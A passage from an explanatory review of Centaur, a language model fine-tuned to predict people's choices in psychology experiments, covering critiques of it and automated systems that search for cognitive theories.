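The researchers started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They kept its 70 billion parameters fixed and added about 100 million new ones, which they adjusted so that the model gave higher probabilities to the responses people had made. Training scored the model only on these responses, not on the instructions or the outcomes, so it learned about people's choices rather than how psychologists write. One pass through the data took about five days on a single chip.

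When Centaur predicts a choice, it has access to everything earlier in the transcript, including the person's own previous choices. Much of the later argument is about how heavily it relies on those choices.

### New people, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues scored Centaur with the log-likelihood, as in the slot-machine example, but averaged it over choices and reversed the sign, so lower scores are better. The table also shows each score as the typical probability the model gave to the person's actual choice.

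| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| A third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None |

For the top row, the researchers kept back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur predicted their choices better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment.

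The new cover story was tested on the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places and a second choice there may earn a reward. Psych-101 includes a version with spaceships, and the test used magic carpets instead. The third option came from Maggie's farm, a version of the slot-machine task. Psych-101 contains slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so adding a third option is a fairly small step. The specialised model did badly because its parameters came from a two-option task, with a score not far from the 1.10 of random guessing. Logical reasoning was a bigger step, since the researchers had deliberately left all logical reasoning experiments out of the training data. Centaur also clearly beat Llama in five of six further tests, which included moral dilemmas and economic games. In the sixth, the difference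 could have been due to chance.

The comparison with the specialised models somewhat favoured Centaur. Each specialised model used one set of parameters, fitted to everybody in the training data, to predict the choices of new people. It therefore used the same learning rate for a cautious person and an erratic one, while Centaur could use a person's first fifty choices to adjust its later predictions. This difference probably explains some of Centaur's lead.

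The paper has direct evidence of how much earlier choices help. The researchers estimated a noise ceiling for two experiments, one of them the large set of gambles that Peterson and colleagues collected. Centaur exceeded the ceiling, which was possible because the estimate assumes that a choice depends only on the current problem, while Centaur could also use the person's earlier choices. Without those earlier choices, Centaur did about as well as the specialised models and got roughly halfway to the ceiling.

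Centaur also behaved like people when it did tasks by itself, a check that careful modellers make. In a two-option task, it earned 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In the two-step task, some simulated runs looked like planning, some like habit and some like a mixture, as in the human data. This is better evidence than the prediction scores, because the model had no real person's choices to use as input.

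The researchers also linked Centaur to response times and brain scans. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, against 77% for the specialised models. Activity inside Centaur also predicted brain scans better than activity inside Llama did. But in the two-step task, the best-predicted region was the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press the buttons. Centaur may therefore have predicted brain activity there mainly because it predicted which button they would press.

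### Using Centaur to repair a readable theory

Some of a theory's mistakes are unavoidable because people choose partly at random. Scientific regret minimisation, the method that Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths used on the Moral Machine data, separates these mistakes from the ones worth fixing. If a powerful but uninterpretable model correctly predicts a choice that the theory gets wrong, the theory must be missing something.

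The method normally requires a huge data set to train the powerful model. Binz and colleagues used Centaur instead of training a new model, which let them study an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. People chose between two products that four experts had each rated good or bad. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time.

The original study considered three strategies people might use: counting the good ratings, adding up the ratings weighted by each expert's accuracy, or following the best expert who rates the two products differently. Binz and colleagues prompted the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' choices. One of its explanations was that people count good ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. The researchers wrote this strategy as an equation, which predicted choices better than any of the original three.

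Centaur still did much better, so they looked at the ten choices where it had the largest lead. Here is one of them:

| Expert's accuracy | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Good | Bad |
| 80% | Bad | Good |
| 70% | Bad | Good |
| 60% | Good | Good |

Product B has more good ratings, so DeepSeek-R1's rule picks B. The participant picked A. All ten choices had this pattern, in which someone sided with a more accurate expert against the majority. The researchers therefore replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average:

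value = σ × (expert score) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

The expert score gives 1 point for a good rating from the best expert, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for the others. The weight σ is between 0 and 1 and can differ between people. If σ is 0.9, product A is worth 0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.21, and product B is worth 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.09, so the person picks A. If the least accurate expert had rated A bad, A's value would fall to 1.00 and the person would pick B, because at this weight the best expert's rating outweighs those of two others but not all three.

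The researchers compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Lower scores are better. DeepSeek-R1's rule scored 181.7. The weighted average, a one-line equation, scored 71.7, about the same as the 72.5 for Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters.

This is the most convincing use of Centaur in the paper, though the researchers seem to have found the flaw and measured the improvement on the same participants. It would be better to test the improvement on a new group. The method also assumes that Centaur predicts choices from the features of the problem. If it had predicted A because the person kept pressing the same key, its success would not have been evidence about how people weigh experts.

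### Does Centaur use the task?

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task or on the record of earlier choices by removing each separately. On some tasks, Centaur beat the specialised models even without any information about the task. On others, it did worse than those models without the earlier choices. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate them.

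In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed their text in three ways. In one version they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In another they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained. In the third they deleted everything except the list of choices.

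| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
|---|---|
| Trials without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Trials with an order to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the list of choices | 2 of 4 |

Centaur did best with the original text, so it was using some of the information removed in the other versions. But Liu and Ding argue that a model that understood the task should have dropped to chance without that information, and answered J when told to. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions.

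Two of these conditions are weaker evidence than they look. In one of the tasks, people learn which trees grow well in which garden, and the trial records describe each tree, the button pressed and the points earned. A human reader could work out most of the task from those records. The instruction to answer J conflicts with the rest of the transcript, which shows a person who does not answer J every time. Centaur is trained to predict that person's choices, so it was right to ignore the instruction. The condition with only the list of choices is stronger evidence. On two tasks, Centaur did better with only that list than specialised models did with the whole task, so beating those models is not good evidence of understanding a task.

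Four tasks are a small sample, and Liu and Ding picked them because Centaur did well on them. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on 27 experiments. They trained eight smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the text step by step. To compare experiments, they measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

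retention = (guessing score − score with less text) / (guessing score − score with full text)

With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.44 with the full text and 0.48 without the instructions, it has kept 0.21/0.25, or 84%, of its advantage over guessing. A negative percentage means the model did worse than guessing once the instructions were removed.

| Text | Average retention |
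|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and outcomes replaced by vague words, such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only a brief list of the possible responses and the earlier choices | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made the predictions only slightly worse, which agrees with Liu and Ding. But the models lost nearly all their predictive power when the input no longer included what the person had seen or won, so on average they were not just continuing a pattern of key presses. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. This hardly changed the predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects and order carries no information, but it changed them considerably in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer.

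These results refute the claim that such models generally ignore the task. They are weaker evidence about how much a list of choices can reveal, because the models were not trained on vague transcripts. Unfamiliar text can make a network assign high probability to wrong answers, which would explain why the models did worse than guessing. A model trained only on lists of choices would be a better test. Xie and Zhu's finding was also replicated on the two sequential tasks that both studies examined, so the models seem to use the shortcut in some experiments, though it seems unimportant in most.

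In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur itself on tasks far from its training data. They used nine studies in which programmers read code and answered questions about it, such as what a program would output. Centaur scored 1.63 and Llama 1.85, and Centaur did better in seven of the nine studies. Removing the programmers' earlier answers hurt Llama more than Centaur, the opposite of what we would expect if Centaur relied on a simple shortcut.

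Part of Centaur's lead over Llama probably came from having learned that participants usually respond with a single character, because it was still much better with no code, no task description and no earlier answers. Lehmen and colleagues also had no specialised model to compare it with. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning on laboratory experiments helps elsewhere, but not that Centaur has captured how programmers think.

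### Memory span, response times and ordinary language models

Bowers and colleagues, who had criticised Brain-Score, also tested Centaur. They found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. This is unsurprising, because a person doing a long task forgets most of the earlier trials, while Centaur's design makes tens of thousands of words of transcript available to it at every step. It can learn to predict human forgetting from the memory experiments in Psych-101, but nothing in the network forces it to forget.

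Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether ordinary language models could match Centaur without training on human choices. They gave five models a description of how rewards worked in the two-step task, which the models could look up as they played. They then asked for each decision 150 times and counted how often the answer matched a person's. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with Centaur's published 0.51 on the magic-carpet version. The researchers warn that the scores aren't strictly comparable, because theirs come from counting answers and Centaur's from exact probabilities.

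A bigger problem is that the good scores seem to depend on information that neither people nor Centaur had. Participants have to choose before finding out the reward, but the models could look up the current trial's reward. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed it in a control experiment, two of the models scored 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing. The good scores therefore don't show that ordinary models can replace Centaur.

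The same paper rates Centaur's "cognitive plausibility" at 0.42 out of 1. Centaur gets 0.96 for matching human performance, 0.37 for generality, because it can't see or move, and 0.17 for using the mechanisms found in theories of human learning. The last score counts for half of the total. One required mechanism is changing the model's weights after each reward, which Centaur never does. But neural networks can learn from examples in their input without changing their weights, as Raventós and colleagues showed with regression problems. The low rating depends partly on whether this counts as learning.

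Da Pelo and colleagues argue more convincingly that the 87% figure for response times mostly reflects Centaur's success at predicting choices. The uncertainty used to predict response times is calculated from Centaur's choice probabilities, so a model that predicts choices well will tend to predict response times well too. Centaur also doesn't explain why people take as long as they do to respond.

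### The charge of behaviour without cognition

*Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur would not be on the way to a theory of the mind even if it had passed all of these tests. The paper, several of whose authors work on cognitive architectures, praises Psych-101 and the way Centaur lets researchers model an experiment without writing a new program. But it argues that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that Centaur proposes none. It calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition".

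They argue that a real theory rules out some possible results. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to remember an event better as time passes. But a model trained the same way as Centaur could probably also fit invented data showing these patterns. And if Centaur had predicted badly, nobody would know whether the fault lay in the data, the training method, the network's design or one of its 70 billion parameters.

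This is right about the method but less so about the finished model, which makes definite predictions that can be wrong. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a study in which participants had to guess the moves of either a person or an artificial player in economic games. Centaur was right about the human moves 64% of the time and about the artificial ones 35% of the time, a pattern the original participants had also shown. So it has picked up something specific to people. But its errors, unlike the failure of DeepSeek-R1's rule, don't point to an idea that a psychologist could revise.

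*Not Even Wrong* also notes that Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with 14 cognitive and statistical models, none of them built in an architecture such as ACT-R or Soar. That is a fair objection to calling these models the state of the art, especially since Binz and colleagues present their work as continuing Newell's search for a unified theory.

The same group took the argument further in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026). They imagine a being that can perfectly describe any task, including the procedure used to carry it out. The being compares all 12,720 pairs of the 160 experiments in Psych-101 and finds no differences, because in each one Centaur receives some text and predicts what comes next. They argue that Centaur is reading a story about somebody in an experiment and guessing how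 it continues, so it has one ability rather than a separate one for each experiment.

The conclusion follows almost entirely from how generally the demon describes the procedure. At a sufficiently general level, the brain also does only one thing, which is to turn signals from the senses into signals to the muscles, but that doesn't make chess and juggling the same task. The important question is whether Centaur carries out different steps inside the network when it predicts a gambler and when it predicts someone recalling a list, and the demon doesn't examine those steps. But Orr and colleagues are right that predicting a participant is different from being one, because people in a slot-machine experiment want the money, and Centaur was trained to predict what they do.

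Binz and colleagues claim less than some of their critics suggest. They describe a general predictive model as a first step, and turning it into a unified theory as the next. They propose to look inside Centaur for hypotheses about how people process information, then test these in new experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong*, an earlier draft called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but they toned this down for publication. To check whether fine-tuning on any data would have improved predictions, they also tested versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning, role play or following instructions. None predicted people better than plain Llama. Binz and colleagues and their critics still disagree about whether prediction is the right place to start.

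### Smaller models and unseen tasks

Centaur's size matters little for the experiments it was trained on. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned 14 models ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. With enough added trainable parameters, a 600-million-parameter model predicted new participants' choices as well as their reproduction of Centaur did. They also tested their models on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. The ranges below are for the eight models easiest to compare, and lower is still better.

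| | New people, familiar experiments | Unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models, best to worst | 0.51 to 0.54 | 0.79 to 1.03 |
| Best model without fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat it | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

A small fine-tuned model can therefore look like an excellent model of human behaviour if it is tested only on experiments like those it was trained on. On unseen experiments, most of the fine-tuned models did worse than a larger model that had never trained on Psych-101. Adding more participants to the same experiments brought smaller and smaller gains. Oh and Gobet suspect that adding more kinds of experiment would help more, but they didn't test this.

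They suggest using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, and so how much a readable theory could improve. This use suits scientific regret minimisation, but their results support it only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

The Centaur group has since built Psych-201, a data set about 3.5 times as large. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* to study the extra training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. According to Oh and Gobet, this training made models of every family and size less like people. A likely reason is that developers reward an assistant for good answers, while people in experiments often give bad ones.

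Other groups have trained models on data beyond laboratory experiments. Be.FM uses the behavioural science literature, and Socrates uses large social-science surveys that include details such as the respondents' age. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur, four versions of Socrates and 15 other models on 12 tasks, most of which involved economic games or a personality questionnaire. It scored the models on how well they predicted individual people's responses and on whether their predictions had the right spread across a population.

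These two goals can conflict. Suppose a third of players give away nothing, a third give $5 and a third give $10. A model that predicts $5 for everybody is wrong by $3.33 on average, but its predictions don't vary between people. A model that predicts the three amounts equally often, at random, matches the spread but is wrong by $4.44 on average.

Centaur came 18th of the 20 models at predicting individuals and second at predicting populations. The table compares it with a general model of the same size and with Claude Opus 5, which came first on individuals. The "gap" is the distance between the predicted and real distributions, so a smaller gap is better.

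| Task | Centaur | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer from a person's demographics, share correct | 24.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| The same, gap | 0.43 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| Next move in a game, average error on a scale of 0 to 100 | 23.3 | 27.0 | 17.7 |
| The same, gap | 11.1 | 15.3 | 11.5 |

Averaged over nine tasks, Centaur's predictions varied 93% as much as people's answers, while those of the leading general models varied only 53% to 70% as much. Fine-tuning on real choices seems to have made the variation in Centaur's predictions more realistic, even on tasks it hadn't trained on. Fine-tuning helped much less with predicting what a particular person would do.

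Socrates had mixed results in predicting individuals. It was trained on surveys, but its four versions predicted only about 24% of survey answers correctly when given only the person's demographics. Two of them also scored zero on an economics contest, so their fine-tuning had damaged other abilities. But another version beat Centaur on nearly every individual measure, and made the smallest errors of any model when predicting a person's behaviour in one game from their behaviour in others.

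Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two general models on a wider mixture of games, surveys and research papers. Scores improved by 46% to 63% for populations but only by 4% to 12% for individuals. The training tasks targeted the same abilities as the benchmark, so the evaluation did not test transfer to unseen tasks.

### What a transcript leaves out

Binz and colleagues chose experiments that they could put into words without losing much, and they acknowledge that this biases Psych-101 against experiments that are harder to describe. Their participants also come mainly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Each person appears in only one experiment, so researchers can't use Psych-101 or Psych-201 to test whether a person's learning rate carries over from one task to another, as they could with Eckstein and colleagues' data.

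Centaur's most obvious gap is perception. In one Psych-101 experiment, people had to press a button when they saw one colour and hold back when they saw another. The transcript labels these "colour1" and "colour2", so Centaur doesn't have to tell them apart by sight. On this task, it therefore isn't a task-performing model in Carvalho and Lampinen's sense.

The same experiment is difficult for people because they have to respond quickly, and they sometimes press before they can stop themselves. Centaur just reads the delay in the transcript as a number of milliseconds. *Not Even Wrong* suggests giving people the written version and checking whether they behave as they did in the original. If they don't, predicting the transcript may have little to do with the ability the experiment was designed to measure.

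Transcripts usually record which button somebody pressed but not how they reached for it, so they leave out almost all movement. This doesn't matter for some questions, but in Francis and colleagues' experiments, people in virtual reality pushed a man off a bridge far more often than people who read the dilemma said they would. A model trained on written dilemmas will learn the readers' answers.

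Adding different experiments could partly cover social interaction. Binz and colleagues plan to add more economic games and social psychology, and a transcript can include what players type to each other, though it can't easily include tone of voice or glances. Each transcript also follows only one participant, so it treats the other players' moves as fixed events, when in a real group those players are reacting too. To predict how a public goods game will turn out, a researcher would have to run a copy of the model for every player and let the copies respond to one another, and small errors in each could add up over 30 rounds.

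## Automated search for cognitive theories

DeepSeek-R1 suggested how people weigh expert ratings, but researchers had to turn its idea into an equation, find the flaw and correct it. Newer systems automate most of this work. A language model writes a theory as a short program, the system fits the program to people's behaviour and scores it on held-out data, and the language model then tries to write one that scores better.

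Suppose a search starts with the slot-machine learner. The language model receives a description of the task, the learner's code and its score, and it suggests a bonus, k, for whichever machine the person chose last:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(Q_A − Q_B) − kL))

Here L is 1 if the last choice was A and −1 if it was B. An ordinary optimisation routine, not the language model, then finds the values of a, b and k that best fit part of the data. If these are 0.3, 3 and 0.3, the predictions for the invented player's three held-out choices change as follows:

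| Held-out choice | Old program's probability | New program's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A again | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Switch to B | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| B again | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Log-likelihood | −1.56 | −1.51 |

The new program does worse on the switch but better on the two repeats, so its total is slightly higher. The search adds it to a pool of programs and gives the language model high-scoring programs from this pool as examples when it writes the next one. A search may repeat this a few hundred or a hundred thousand times.

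### Programs for learning from reward

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted a tool previously used for mathematical problems to search for programs that predict how three species learn from reward. For each species, their version, CogFunSearch, found programs that beat the best model researchers had written by hand.

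Its successor, DataDIVER, also searches for simple programs. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) ran it on five data sets, using half of the subjects for the search and the other half for the final test. The table shows how much, in percentage points, the best-fitting programs raised the typical probability given to a subject's actual choice.

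| Subjects and task | Compared with the handcrafted model | Compared with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four options | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two options | +0.5 | No clear difference |
| Flies, two odours | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Monkeys, three pictures | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | +1.4 | +0.2 |

The gain is large only for people. But overall, the programs predict about as well as neural networks. This matters because neural networks had been the best predictors of such choices but are hard to interpret.

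The best-fitting programs were also hard to read. They took about 13 times as much effort to understand as the handcrafted models, according to a formula that counts variables and operations. DataDIVER therefore runs a second search for shorter programs that keep a set share of the improvement. The shortest programs kept at least half of it and were simpler than the handcrafted models.

One discovery was that, for people choosing among four options, the programs worked just as well if the latest reward simply replaced the chosen option's old value. The researchers found this by removing parts of the code, which had seemed to move the value gradually towards the latest reward, as the slot-machine rule does. The values of the other options drifted towards the average of recent rewards. A large reward two turns ago therefore no longer helps the option that gave it, but it has raised the values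 of the others, so it should encourage switching. Ordinary reward learning predicts the opposite. Kasenberg and colleagues re-analysed the data and found the switching pattern that the programs predict. A new experiment would be stronger evidence, because the search had already used data from the same task.

This case also shows why readable code can mislead. The language model was trained on psychological literature, so it gives its variables names like "learning rate" or "perseveration" and arranges them in familiar equations. A reader of the original code would have concluded that people learn gradually in this task. Kasenberg and colleagues say that such programs are only candidate hypotheses about brain processes, and suggest testing them with brain recordings and very different behavioural experiments.

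Other methods start with a neural network instead of a language model. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes SPICE, which trains a network to predict behaviour and then searches for short equations that reproduce what the network does. For example, the search might start with many possible terms for how a value changes. If only 0.3r and −0.3Q remain, the result is the slot-machine rule with a learning rate of 0.3. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, made the network small enough to understand and found that one to four units often predict choices better than classical models. According to Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, equation searches depend less on a language model's prior assumptions, but they can express fewer kinds of theory.

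### Good scores from invalid programs

A program can also score well by using information the participant didn't have, including, in the extreme case, the choice it is supposed to predict. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a system built to prevent this. Its Validator changes the data from later trials and rejects any program whose current prediction changes as a result. It also rejects programs that use the current choice or produce random predictions. A second component, the Cleaner, looks for parameters that duplicate one another or hardly differ between people, and prompts the language model to remove them.

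Kwon and colleagues compared DisCo with GeCCo, an earlier system by Milena Rmus and colleagues in which a language model also writes and revises cognitive models in Python. Each system started from an established model and wrote 200 candidates per run. The scores below are averages per person on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better.

| Task | Established model | DisCo | GeCCo, valid runs only | DisCo starting from almost nothing |
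|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (548 people) | 255 | 221 | 232 | 241 |
| Learning (386 people) | 76 | 74 | 81 | 71 |
| Memory (1,358 people) | 62 | 56 | 838 | 52 |

All of DisCo's final programs were valid, compared with three out of five of GeCCo's on each task. GeCCo lets the language model edit the code that calculates the score, and in some runs the probabilities didn't add up to one. GeCCo's memory score is far worse than guessing, which would give about 70. GeCCo's programs may have overfitted, because it searches without holding back any of a person's data. The final test also followed DisCo's procedure.

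The established model helped DisCo on the planning task but seems to have held it back on the other two. An established theory can therefore limit an automated search as well as guide it.

When Kwon and colleagues switched off both the Validator and the Cleaner in one version of the planning search, the average score improved from 221 to 158. The improvement probably came from invalid programs, though it would have looked like a breakthrough from the scores alone.

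Passing these checks doesn't make a program the right explanation. In the learning task, the best of three options changes every 15 trials. The established model explains differences between people by how they react to good and bad news, with one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones. DisCo's program explains them by how quickly people forget, with a single learning rate and values that fade for unchosen options. The data favour forgetting only modestly. But the new theory predicts that the longer people have ignored an option, the longer they will take to return to it, so an experiment could help decide between the two.

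### AutoCog runs its own experiments

Choosing that experiment is the next step to automate. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built AutoCog, which starts with two theories and repeats four steps:

1. A language model designs an experiment on which the two theories disagree, and a measure of which one is right.
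2. The system recruits participants online and collects their choices.
3. Both theories simulate the experiment. The system compares the simulated choices with the real ones, and a language model explains what went wrong.
4. A language model rewrites or replaces the weaker theory.

The task was again to choose between two products based on expert ratings, and the starting theories were familiar strategies, such as following the best expert or counting the good ratings.

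Jagadish and colleagues first tested AutoCog on simulated participants whose strategy they knew. Over five cycles, the average squared error between its theories and the true behaviour fell from 0.066 to 0.013. It also recovered odd strategies, such as alternating between the options. But it had trouble when the simulated participants went against the majority of experts, and needed up to 20 cycles to come close. This suggests that it can move beyond ideas common in its language model's training text, though slowly. The theories reproduced behaviour better than they identified its cause: when another language model judged whether they used the true mechanism, the average score was only 0.70 out of 1.

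AutoCog then studied real people, with ten experiments of 25 participants each. Ratings were either good or bad. Its winning theory raises each expert's reliability to a power, which can differ between people, and adds up the results for the experts who like a product. Suppose a 90% reliable expert prefers product A, while experts who are 80% and 70% reliable prefer B:

| Power | Weight for A | Weight for B | Choice |
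|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | B, as if counting |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50 | B, by weighted sum |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.50 | A, as if following the best expert |

The new theory thus uses a single number to include the three rival theories as special cases. It also predicted choices in a study more than ten years old, with an error of 0.038 compared with 0.054 for the best of the three. It isn't entirely new, since GeCCo had arrived at similar models, as had Binz and colleagues.

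AutoCog scores a theory by comparing the share of simulated participants who choose each product with the share of real people who do. It draws the simulated participants' parameters at random from ranges that the theory specifies, rather than fitting them to individuals. This guards against some overfitting, but such averages can hide a mixture of strategies, as Newell warned.

### A new theory and an old idea

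A second run with another 250 people used numerical ratings, such as 4 out of 5. The winner was a weighted sum with diminishing returns, in which an extra point matters less when the rating is already high. If a rating counts as its square root, for example, going from 0 to 1 adds 1, but going from 4 to 5 adds only 0.24.

In a rival theory from the same run, people treat a rating as satisfactory if it reaches some threshold and ignore any further difference. Both theories had an average error of 0.018, and the researchers made the final choice between them. They preferred diminishing returns because its predictions were more definite. It predicted a nearly even split for 20% of the product pairs, compared with 54% for the threshold theory.

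The researchers then preregistered three predictions and tested them on new participants. When diminishing returns and an older theory predicted different choices, people more often made the choice that diminishing returns predicted. When one product had a one-point advantage at the bottom of the scale and the other had a one-point advantage at the top, people chose the first 58% of the time. In the third test, the researchers moved all the ratings up the scale, which should have weakened people's preferences. The preference fell from 77% to 75%, a difference that was barely significant even on a one-sided test.

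These tests rule out a plain weighted sum for many choices, but they didn't include the threshold theory as an alternative, which can also explain the 58% if more people set their threshold near the bottom of the scale than near the top. Jagadish and colleagues call diminishing sensitivity a "new and confirmed fact", though they acknowledge that it echoes prospect theory. It seems fairer to call it an old idea that AutoCog extended to expert ratings.

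### Theories found on simulated people

Recruiting participants is slow and expensive, so in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran AutoCog for 25 cycles with Centaur in place of people. They then tested the resulting theories on the ten human experiments with numerical ratings, none of which this search had used. The typical gap is the square root of the error, in percentage points.

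| Theory | Where it came from | Error | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Search on people | 0.018 | 13 |
| Threshold | Search on people | 0.018 | 13 |
| Stop early or add up | Search on Centaur | 0.021 | 14 |
| Compare with the largest difference | Search on Centaur | 0.034 | 18 |
| Follow the best expert | Starting theory | 0.110 | 33 |
| Count the wins | Starting theory | 0.161 | 40 |

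In the better of the two Centaur theories, people consult the most reliable expert first and stop if that expert sees a big enough difference. Otherwise they go on to the next, and if no expert settles it, they add everything up. This theory did almost as well as the two from the search on people, which had the advantage of being developed on these ten experiments. Centaur can therefore be useful for finding theories even though it differs from people in some ways. The comparison would be more impressive if it included a plain weighted sum, which is a stronger rival than either starting theory.

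Jagadish and colleagues argue that, for the search to work, Centaur only has to be accurate enough to tell competing theories apart. Suppose 75% of people would choose A, and one theory predicts 80% while another predicts 30%. A simulator's estimate of 65% would still favour the right theory. If the theories instead predicted 72% and 66%, the same estimate would favour the wrong one. The researchers recommend switching to human participants when predictions are this close, or when the experiments move far from Centaur's training data.

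The ratings task suited Centaur well. Centaur had trained on a version with good and bad ratings. Each choice was independent of the last, and participants never learned whether they were right, so Centaur had little chance to use its known shortcuts. On another task, the search might produce a theory of Centaur's mistakes, and AutoCog couldn't detect this without human data.

The table also contains three quite different accounts of people's thinking, with errors between 0.018 and 0.021. People may shrink large ratings, sort them into good and bad, or stop as soon as one expert is decisive. More cycles on the same task might distinguish these theories, but the order in which people look at the ratings would be more direct evidence.

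### Better predictions from longer theories

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto-Psych, which also designs experiments and recruits participants online. The paper applies it to three classic problems. In one, people judge which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. In another, they hear a word such as "glasses" and guess which of several figures the speaker means. In the third, they judge whether a number such as 64 belongs with examples such as 8, 16 and 32. For the third problem, Auto-Psych selected data from an existing set of 272,700 answers instead of running new experiments.

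On all three problems, it found models that predicted people's behaviour better than the leading published models. In a preregistered test of the word-guessing models on 1,108 new people, the winning models from two of the three runs clearly beat the best starting model, but the winner of the third run did not.

The winning models for coin flips and word guessing each have 17 general parameters, while no starting model for either problem had more than seven. The coin-flip model also has six for each person. Prystawski and colleagues removed one mechanism at a time to test whether the models needed them all. Some were useless. The word-guessing model, for instance, contained a rule about black-and-white pictures, although none of the pictures were black and white. But removing more mechanisms soon made the predictions worse, and the trimmed models still had more parameters than the starting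 models. Either people's judgements are this complicated, or a simpler theory exists that the search didn't find. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fit better without giving psychologists a satisfying explanation.

### Programs for wrong answers

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied problems with more possible answers than those above. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and draw the answer for a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

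The researchers took a program for each correct rule and had a language model change up to eight lines to reproduce a particular wrong answer. They ran each edited program and kept only those that produced that wrong answer. This worked for 49% of 7,402 human errors on 723 puzzles, and for 51% to 63% of the errors made by two language models.

Some patterns held across hundreds of puzzles. On the puzzles with handwritten solutions, the programs that the method found for wrong answers were 19% shorter than those solutions, while the programs it found for correct answers were 5% shorter. About a fifth of the human errors that the method could explain came from rules that fitted some of the examples but not all. People may be settling for a simple rule that seems good enough. The language models' errors showed the same tendency, and in the one model tested at several levels of reasoning effort,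 the tendency was stronger at lower levels. But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles.

Typically, two programs produced each wrong answer. To see how often the method finds the right one, the researchers tested it on 148 errors they had created with known programs. It almost always found a program that gave the same answer, but it recovered the exact program only about two-thirds of the time. Even the right program would describe the rule a person used, not how they came up with it. The method also builds each program from a wrong answer already given, so it explains past errors but doesn't predict what the next person will draw.

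### Broader theories, or better ones for single tasks?

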